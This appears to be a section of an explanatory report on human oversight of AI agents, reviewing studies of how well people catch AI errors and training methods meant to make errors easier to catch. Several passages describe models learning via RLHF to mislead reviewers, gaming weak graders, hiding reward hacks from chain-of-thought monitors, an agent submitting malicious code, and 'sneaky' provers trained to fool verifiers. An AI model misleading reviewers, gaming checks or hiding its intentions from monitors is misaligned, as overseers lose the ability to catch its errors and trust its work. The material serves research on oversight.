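People who answer a question before seeing an AI's advice may still use that advice poorly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo and two colleagues had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions alone, then answer again after seeing a language model's advice. Three aids, one of which highlighted uncertainty, reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment does not show how much that step helped.

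Mitchell and colleagues recommend the method for overseers of agents, partly because it leaves a record of what the person thought beforehand, but they do not test it. An agent's work may take a person days to repeat. In that case, the overseer cannot commit to a complete answer in advance, but can still commit to something narrower, such as the range a total should fall in or the fact a decision depends on.

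Doing this for every item would also be tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave people with subject expertise 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or on known weaknesses of the AI. The interface should therefore ask for a committed judgement only where a mistake is plausible and would be serious.

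### A screen for the second payment

The accounts department can apply all of this before the bank releases the second €6,200. Before the clerk sees any recommendation, ordinary software applies the rule described earlier and searches the ledger for a payment with the same supplier, order and amount. It finds one, so it shows the clerk a comparison instead of a simple approval prompt.

| Part of the screen | What it contains | Where it comes from |
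|---|---|---|
| Proposed payment | €6,200 to the packaging supplier, held until four o'clock | Payment system |
| Similar payment | €6,200 already paid on the same order this month | Ledger |
| Two invoices side by side | Same delivery and amount, different invoice and tax numbers | Original documents |
| Covering email | The full message in which the supplier explains the replacement | Mailbox |
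| Deliveries | One delivery for the two invoices | Warehouse records |

Above the table is one question: "How many debts do these two invoices represent?" The clerk can answer one, two or "cannot tell". Only then does the screen reveal the rest:

| Part of the screen | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Agent's decision | Pay as a new bill |
| Agent's assumption | A new invoice number means a new debt |
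| Requirement: the debt is still unpaid | Not verified, because the agent checked only the invoice number |

If the clerk answers "one", the software cancels the payment and marks the new invoice as a replacement. If she answers "two", she can release the payment. If she cannot tell, the payment stays on hold while she calls the supplier.

The screen leaves out the agent's plan and most of its steps, because they would look just as reasonable if the second delivery were genuine. Anyone who wants to investigate can follow a link to the full trace. The screen shows the whole email because a model choosing an excerpt could miss the important sentence, just as the agent did. A fixed rule compares the requirement with the log and produces the "not verified" mark, so the agent cannot mark the requirement as verified itself.

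Suppose 20 of the month's 200 invoices have a match because of identical weekly deliveries, and each takes the clerk three minutes to check. She would spend an hour a month on them, well within the five minutes per payment that she already has. She can settle most of these cases quickly because the warehouse records will show two deliveries. Services leave no delivery record, so for those she will have to rely more on the invoices and emails.

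Nobody has tested this screen, and its designer knew which error to expect. The ledger search also needs to allow for small differences in the amount. If the supplier had corrected the amount to €6,150 as well as the tax number, a search for exactly €6,200 would have found nothing, and the clerk would have seen an ordinary payment.

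## Whether people find errors in finished work

If the clerk lets the second payment of €6,200 through, she can still find the mistake when she reviews the month's accounts. In that review she can see the whole result and has more time than an approval prompt allows. Researchers have tested programmers, doctors and data workers on similar reviews by giving them AI output with deliberately planted errors.

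### Silent errors in an agent's code

Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments for *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026. Their analysis covers 36 programmers aged 19 to 35. Six described themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up members' charges and one that merges overlapping class times.

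The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent error and one with a visible error. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in their work. The function with the silent error passed these checks, while the one with the visible error failed them and came with a comment that exposed the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first round they saw how their three solutions had done.

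Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the error. In the billing task, the agent ignored refunds, and 9 of 12 people fixed the error. In the timetable task, the agent wrote "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", which merged back-to-back classes. Only 1 of 12 people fixed that error. A different set of six errors could have produced a very different average.

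People with more Python skill fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were very few beginners or advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how well people found the agent's mistakes, even for those who often gave agents long tasks.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had missed an error. After 34 of the 43 missed errors (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on tasks with silent errors barely fell after they saw their first-round results, from 4.17 to 4.09. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Samuel Kaufman and others that also found programmers were overconfident when judging AI-written assertions, which are statements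 that should hold true when a program runs.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for errors they fixed and 3.49 for errors they missed. But the ratings tracked checking only within one person's work, and people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones. A manager could therefore treat a drop below a reviewer's usual rating as a sign that she had checked less, but could not use the ratings to compare two reviewers.

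Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairs, since participants could only repair errors they had found. Those who fixed the error also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 per cent compared with 43), which would fit with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would succeed.

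### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the automatic checks, such as running the code again or asking the agent about it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case step by step and counted what went wrong in the 43 cases where the error survived.

| How far the participant got | Missed errors |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
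| Tested a particular requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never had evidence that could have revealed the error. In the billing task, for instance, the supplied example gave the right answer, and so did a test with a cancelled charge, because the agent had handled cancellations correctly. A charge of €50 followed by a refund of €50 would have exposed the fault, since the total should be zero and the agent's code made it €50. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could go wrong with refunds. In another task, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried a mixture, and found the error.

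Asking the agent to "check the code" was one of the general checks that usually failed. An agent that has misread a requirement may misread it again. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 software repair tasks. On one task, an agent submitted a plausible repair in all five attempts but made the same misinterpretation each time. Plausible but wrong repairs made up 68 per cent of the failed runs by GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

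Such errors also arise when nobody plants them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents repaired code with security problems, and confirmed 170 silent failures. Neither tests nor review by a language model was enough to detect them. The tasks focused on security, so the failure rate of about one run in six may not apply to other programming.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors (28 per cent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51 per cent) in the second. They made extra checks no more often, in about 92 per cent of cases in the first round and 91 per cent in the second. The clearest change was in how often they recognised the error, which rose from 31 to 54 per cent.

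Seeing their results between rounds may have helped participants. One who had failed a task suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully afterwards. But everyone saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing them from the effect of practice. A reviewer who suspects a trap is also more alert than one who has approved an agent's work for months without incident.

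### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Contrary to their expectation, Dissanayake and colleagues found that, overall, people did not check more closely after seeing the agent fail. Participants fixed 39 per cent of silent errors that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 per cent of those that came after it.

Timing seemed to matter, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the error came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this pattern held generally, it would make oversight harder, because a working agent usually produces many correct results between failures.

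The comparison is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people and the two groups faced different mixtures of tasks. The easiest error was nine times as likely to be fixed as the hardest. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's success rate, but each rate is based on 11 or 12 attempts, and the researchers name only two tasks that appeared in both groups.

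The published counts also differ by one. The overall rate of 40 per cent implies 14 fixes after a visible failure, but the fixes in the two groups add up to 13. If the extra fix belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18 per cent, and the difference between the groups is no longer significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The researchers call the result suggestive.

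### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most of the programmers were not advanced, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. Trials with doctors test people with years of professional training, though still on written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

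The doctors with sound advice in all six cases scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent and were correct in 76.1 per cent of cases. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because the flawed advice was wrong in only three of the six cases. If the second group was also correct 90.5 per cent of the time when its advice was sound, it was correct about 62 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

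The trial's results do not show how often doctors noticed the model's errors. Consulting the model was optional, and only about 70 per cent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A doctor who diagnosed a case correctly may have rejected the bad advice or never read it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

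A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to help doctors catch the AI's errors. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

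The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light could show them which cases needed more scrutiny, while the programmers had no such help with silent errors. The benefit may be smaller with natural errors. The researchers had planted the errors in this study, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. If different models all make the same mistake, the light could stay green.

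Both trials are also limited because they used written cases, in which a doctor who doubts a recommendation cannot ask the patient another question, as they could in a real consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on such tools comes from static text or structured tasks.

### Checking figures against their source

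Reviewers do better when the correct answer is on the same screen, but only if they can recognise it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures so that they could control the errors. On each screen, workers saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions and judged whether the figure given for a particular year and category was correct. After three opening tables, each worker judged seven more, and four of the seven figures were wrong.

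Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When recognising an error required understanding the rules for which figures counted, they caught only 31 per cent, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. A lack of knowledge also led to false alarms. Just 21 per cent of workers accepted a correct figure that made sense only to somebody who knew the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

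Beck and colleagues also varied the effort involved by requiring half of the workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, but there was no difference in a statistical model that accounted for workers' characteristics. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures without making them worse at judging them.

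That reluctance matters if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it does when the company may not get a payment back. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could flag errors and another correct them. In the accounts department, the clerk could mark a payment as doubtful with one click and leave a colleague to work out what the company owed.

Half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus was small and most people could expect to miss it, so this is weak evidence of how professionals would perform with their jobs at risk. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

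### How people respond to errors they know about

People rely less on a system after they see it fail, though perhaps their reliance should fall further. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

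People who had seen the tool fail once in ten tries bid an average of $0.27 for a chance to use it, compared with $0.24 after three failures and $0.21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, that chance would have been worth about $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents, while bids dropped by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why they bid cautiously even when it had done well.

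The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, but the difference ($0.23 against $0.25) was too small to be statistically reliable. In this setting at least, people did not seem to mind that a tool's abilities were uneven.

Anthis and colleagues measured how willing people were to rely on a tool, not how well they could find its mistakes. Participants saw the tool's diagram beside the intended one, and afterwards saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. Someone who misses a silent error gets no such feedback. A clerk who never learns of the second payment will count that month as a success and may check less closely the next month.

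### Errors caught in real work

Professionals have much less at stake in experiments than in their normal work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 111 specialists who saw 2,069 patients and their carers at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with a medical history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists read each report in about 15 seconds.

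The researchers tested whether software could tell the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the others, and it did little better than guessing. They took this as strong evidence that specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. The test is indirect, however, because a specialist who copied a correct diagnosis would write the same note as one who reached it independently, and about two-thirds of the diagnoses in the reports matched the specialist's own. Nobody had planted errors, so the trial cannot show how many wrong diagnoses the specialists would have accepted. The specialists did have the patient in front of them, so they had evidence that did not come from the chatbot.

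People have had clearer success finding errors in medical notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes written by speech recognition software from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

Some newer tools listen to a consultation and draft the whole note. A draft can read well and still leave out a symptom, and hospitals have little evidence on whether doctors catch such errors. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies of these tools measure time saved and the burden on doctors, but not whether reviewers find the mistakes.

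Human review has also stopped deliberate harm by an agent. In a test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent submitted a malicious code change to an open-source project, and the maintainer refused it. Maintainers who review strangers' code have reason to expect that some of it will be bad, and they can usually refuse it easily. But a clerk reviewing her own company's agent expects the work to be right, and every payment she questions delays closing the accounts.

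### Why the results differ

| Study | Reviewers | What was at stake for them | Share of outputs that were wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Nothing beyond the study | One-third silently, one-third visibly | Fixed 39% of silent errors |
| First physician trial | 44 doctors | No real patients | Half, for one group | Scored 73%, against 85% with sound advice |
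| Qazi and colleagues | 72 doctors | No real patients | Half | Scored 7.6 points higher with warning signals |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowd workers | A small bonus, for half of them | Four of the last seven | Caught 31% to 82%, depending on the error |
| Anthis and colleagues | 577 members of the public | Up to $0.50 a task | 10%, 30% or 50% | Bid less after seeing more errors |
| Tao and colleagues | 111 specialists | Their own patients | Unknown | No sign of copying in their notes |

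The last column mixes several measures, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other. Dissanayake and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the participant fixed it, while Beck and colleagues counted it once the worker rejected the figure. If the programmers had only needed to recognise their errors, they would have scored about 45 per cent instead of 39.

Detection rates probably depend more on the kind of error than on the kind of reviewer. Success ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across the six programming tasks, and from 31 to 82 per cent across the errors in the emissions tables, even though the reviewers in each experiment came from the same pool. In both experiments, people did badly when they had to know or work out a rule to notice the error. A company can therefore learn little from a published detection rate unless its own agent makes similar errors.

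Expertise helps too, but researchers have rarely separated it from having something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used crowd workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Wrong suggestions can still mislead experts badly. In the mammogram study that Sánchez reviews, the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

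People might check more carefully when mistakes have real consequences than they did in these experiments. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth more effort. But in most of the experiments between a third and two-thirds of the outputs were wrong, which gave people far more reason to stay alert than a mostly reliable agent would. When Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command per session, they blocked only 14 per cent. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences in an ordinary office, so the figure there could be higher or lower than 39 per cent.

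Finally, reviewers had different evidence to check the output against. The crowd workers could compare it with the original table, and the specialists could compare it with the patient. The programmers had to devise a test. The people in Microsoft's comparison of displays, who caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, had mostly the evidence the agent had gathered.

A company can change this last condition more easily than it can change its staff. If the clerk in the month-end review reran the ledger's duplicate check, she would learn nothing new, just as the programmers learned nothing new by rerunning the supplied example. She needs a check that would give a different result if the company had paid a debt twice. Many suppliers send a monthly statement of what they have billed and received. If the packaging supplier's statement lists one bill for €6,200 and two payments, she can see the mistake without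 knowing how the agent made it.

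## Training models whose errors people can catch

The packaging supplier's statement would help the clerk whichever agent the company used. But some agents' mistakes are easier to spot than others', partly because of how the agents were trained. The provider usually does this training, so the company can influence it mainly by asking, before buying, what the provider rewarded.

### How training on approval rewards work that looks right

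Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into an assistant. People first rate the model's answers or pick the better of two. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the developers adjust the original model over many rounds so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

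This process rewards approval, which depends on more than correctness:

approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × w

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 90 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 0.54 + 0.16 = 70 per cent. If the model learns to get 70 per cent of answers right, approval rises to 75 per cent. Approval rises by the same amount if the model gets no more answers right but people approve 52.5 per cent of its wrong ones. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

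*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real reviewers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one model for this task on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other task was programming. People in a pilot study mostly checked code with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests.

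Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs caught before training | Wrong outputs caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
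| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After the first kind of training, reviewers misjudged 58.5 per cent of the outputs, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

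After training, the models invented more convincing statistics and argued for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were more tangled, so reviewers relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program.

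Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models did improve, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small even for 2024, and the reviewers had little time, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

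Developers can replace human ratings with automatic grading, but graders have gaps too, as the two simple tests did. *why do models task game*, an investigation of several recent models, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploited such gaps depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Fixing one weak test may therefore leave the model's tendency to exploit gaps in place.

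### Asking when a task is unclear

An agent that asks about an unclear request gives the user a chance to prevent an error. Approval training can discourage this, because a rater who sees a question next to a confident answer may prefer the answer, even if it rests on a guess. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach Language Models to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Michael Zhang and two colleagues instead judged each reply by simulating how the conversation would continue, so a question earned credit if it led to the answer the particular user wanted. This improved the models' scores on ambiguous questions by about 5 per cent compared with judging the immediate reply.

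Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, the rate at which Claude stopped on its own also rose faster than the rate at which users interrupted it.

This doesn't show that it asked at the right moments. Complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that paused at random decisions would also pause more often on them. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the count. When Claude classified the reasons for its own stops, 35 per cent were to offer a choice of approaches and only 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A better test would remove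 an essential detail from half of a set of tasks, then compare how often the agent asked about that detail in each half.

A developer also has to decide how much doubt justifies a question. On a simple cost calculation, the agent should ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of asking.

If answering a question takes €1 of the clerk's time, the agent should ask about a €6,200 payment whenever it sees more than a 0.016 per cent chance of a mistake. It would then ask about nearly every large payment and bring back approval fatigue. The calculation must therefore also include the attention that each question takes from the next one. Even a well-chosen threshold would not have stopped the second payment, because the agent saw nothing unclear about an invoice with a new number.

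### Producing work that people can check

Developers can also reward a model for making its work easy to verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The researchers wanted the pair to be complete, meaning that the prover produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. They also wanted it to be sound, meaning that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trying to fool it.

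In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using samples from earlier rounds. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing correct solutions in the helpful role and convincing incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. As the sneaky solutions became subtler, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that this stricter verifier would accept.

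Over the course of training, human reviewers with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Rewarding correctness removes the incentive to persuade, as Wen and colleagues found, but it doesn't encourage the model to be clear.

The model trained to be checkable solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Reviewers also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. Because the two provers are the same model with different instructions, a provider using this method would also be training the model to be good at producing subtle errors.

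In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check while keeping the same answer. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent with the translator and 57.0 per cent without it. Their version of the older method reached only 22.3 per cent, though they note that it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

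They did not test the rewritten solutions on people. Their faithfulness score of 99.8 per cent measures only how often the final answer stayed the same, so a translator could give a tidy argument that has little to do with how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable if the reader can verify every step of the argument, as in mathematics, but riskier if the reader has to trust some of it.

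Both methods require training problems with known answers. A provider could build a set of invoices for which it knows which debts are real, and reward payment proposals that let a weaker checker spot the duplicates. It would struggle to do the same for the tone of a letter to a late supplier.

### Reporting doubts, shortcuts and failures

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should always guess. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that this kind of scoring encourages confident falsehoods. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

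p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know.

A model can also state its confidence as a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. The models became better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right, without becoming less accurate. As with the mathematics problems, somebody has to know the right answers during training.

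Shortcuts need a different approach, since a model that reports one may lose the reward for the task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after each answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it changed the reward for the answer. The trained model often admitted to faults that its answer had left out. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it broke the rules without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

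Confessions do not prevent misbehaviour, and a model can confess only to what it has detected. The invoice agent treated a new invoice number as a new debt, so it had detected no error to confess. It might still have reported that it had checked only the invoice number. For silent errors, a provider would do better to reward a complete account of what the agent checked than to rely on confessions.

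### Keeping written reasoning informative

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, such as by editing a test so that faulty code passes. In *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to read the reasoning of another model that was writing code. This caught reward hacks far better than watching only actions and outputs, and the weaker GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini.

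OpenAI's researchers found that a little training that penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack could produce more capable and better-behaved agents. Under stronger pressure, however, the models learned to reason without revealing their intentions. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the research, concludes that developers should train only on the final output and never on the reasoning they use to detect misbehaviour.

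Google accidentally broke this rule in one training run by applying a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

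The number of silent hacks may have grown more than the last pair of figures suggests. If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, roughly a fourfold increase. A developer who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

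This was one small run that did not feed into any production model. But Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first.

Anthropic has also made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for several such incidents and warns that researchers may now miss misbehaviour in the affected models or mistake deliberate acts for accidents. Future models could also inherit the problem if developers start their training on the affected models' reasoning. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely heavily on being able to monitor this reasoning.

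Penalising only a model's final output may still make its reasoning less revealing. In small experiments for *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model only for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. The model then left the cheating out of its reasoning as well. The researchers suspect the same could happen in realistic training, though they tested only toy tasks. If they are right, a provider that penalises an agent for admitting shortcuts to the user could lose both the admission and the evidence in the reasoning.

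Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. A clean training record therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning is informative, so a provider needs to test each new model.

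### Training a model to find faults

A critic model looks for faults in another model's work and describes them to a human reviewer, whereas the automated check on an agent's actions decides whether to block a command. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained an influential example for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

The researchers asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The critic model then wrote several critiques of the altered code. Contractors compared the critiques, considering whether each one identified the inserted bug and whether it included problems that did not exist. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the critic.

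The critic is still trained on human approval, so it could learn to make false criticisms sound convincing. The inserted bugs reduce that risk because the contractors know at least one fault that a good critique should mention.

Reviewers preferred the critic's comments to human ones in 63 per cent of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The critic also found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it reported more imaginary ones. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems the critic raised, but more thorough critiques tended to contain more false alarms.

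Later results have been mixed. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Shiven Sinha and others that tested whether models can refute wrong programs by finding an input that makes them fail. The best model, o3-mini, did this for fewer than 9 per cent of the programs, although its ratings suggested it could solve up to 48 per cent of the problems from scratch. Current models are much better at programming, but the result is a reason to test a critic on finding faults instead of on the original task.

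Two 2026 results described earlier also differ. Ratings from three models helped doctors spot bad advice, but review by a model did not reliably detect silent failures in security repairs.

### Whether AI assistance makes people better judges

Even an accurate critic helps only if people use its comments well. In two experiments published in July 2025, Recchia and colleagues studied simpler kinds of assistance. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI chose the right one 75 per cent of the time. Participants in the second experiment knew only that it was correct most of the time.

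In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them also read arguments that a model had written for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55 per cent alone to 71 per cent with the AI, but they would have reached 75 per cent by always accepting its answer.

The opposing arguments made no significant difference overall, but they improved accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong, which matter most for oversight. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs another test. Many people who overcame a wrong answer had drawn out contradictions by questioning the AI in different ways. That method would fail against a model whose wrong answers were consistent with each other.

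The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. A separate group of ten who saw no AI answer also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

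Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of the experiment, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An AI's answer contains many claims, and most may be true even if the conclusion is false. A reviewer who confirms four of them can become more confident in the conclusion without having checked the claim it depends on.

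The list of questions may have failed partly because many of the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of them were likely to help a non-expert. In the first wave, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72 per cent against 74), perhaps because it took time from better lines of research. Neither experiment used a critic trained to find errors, and both used models that are now old, so they don't show that such critics are useless.

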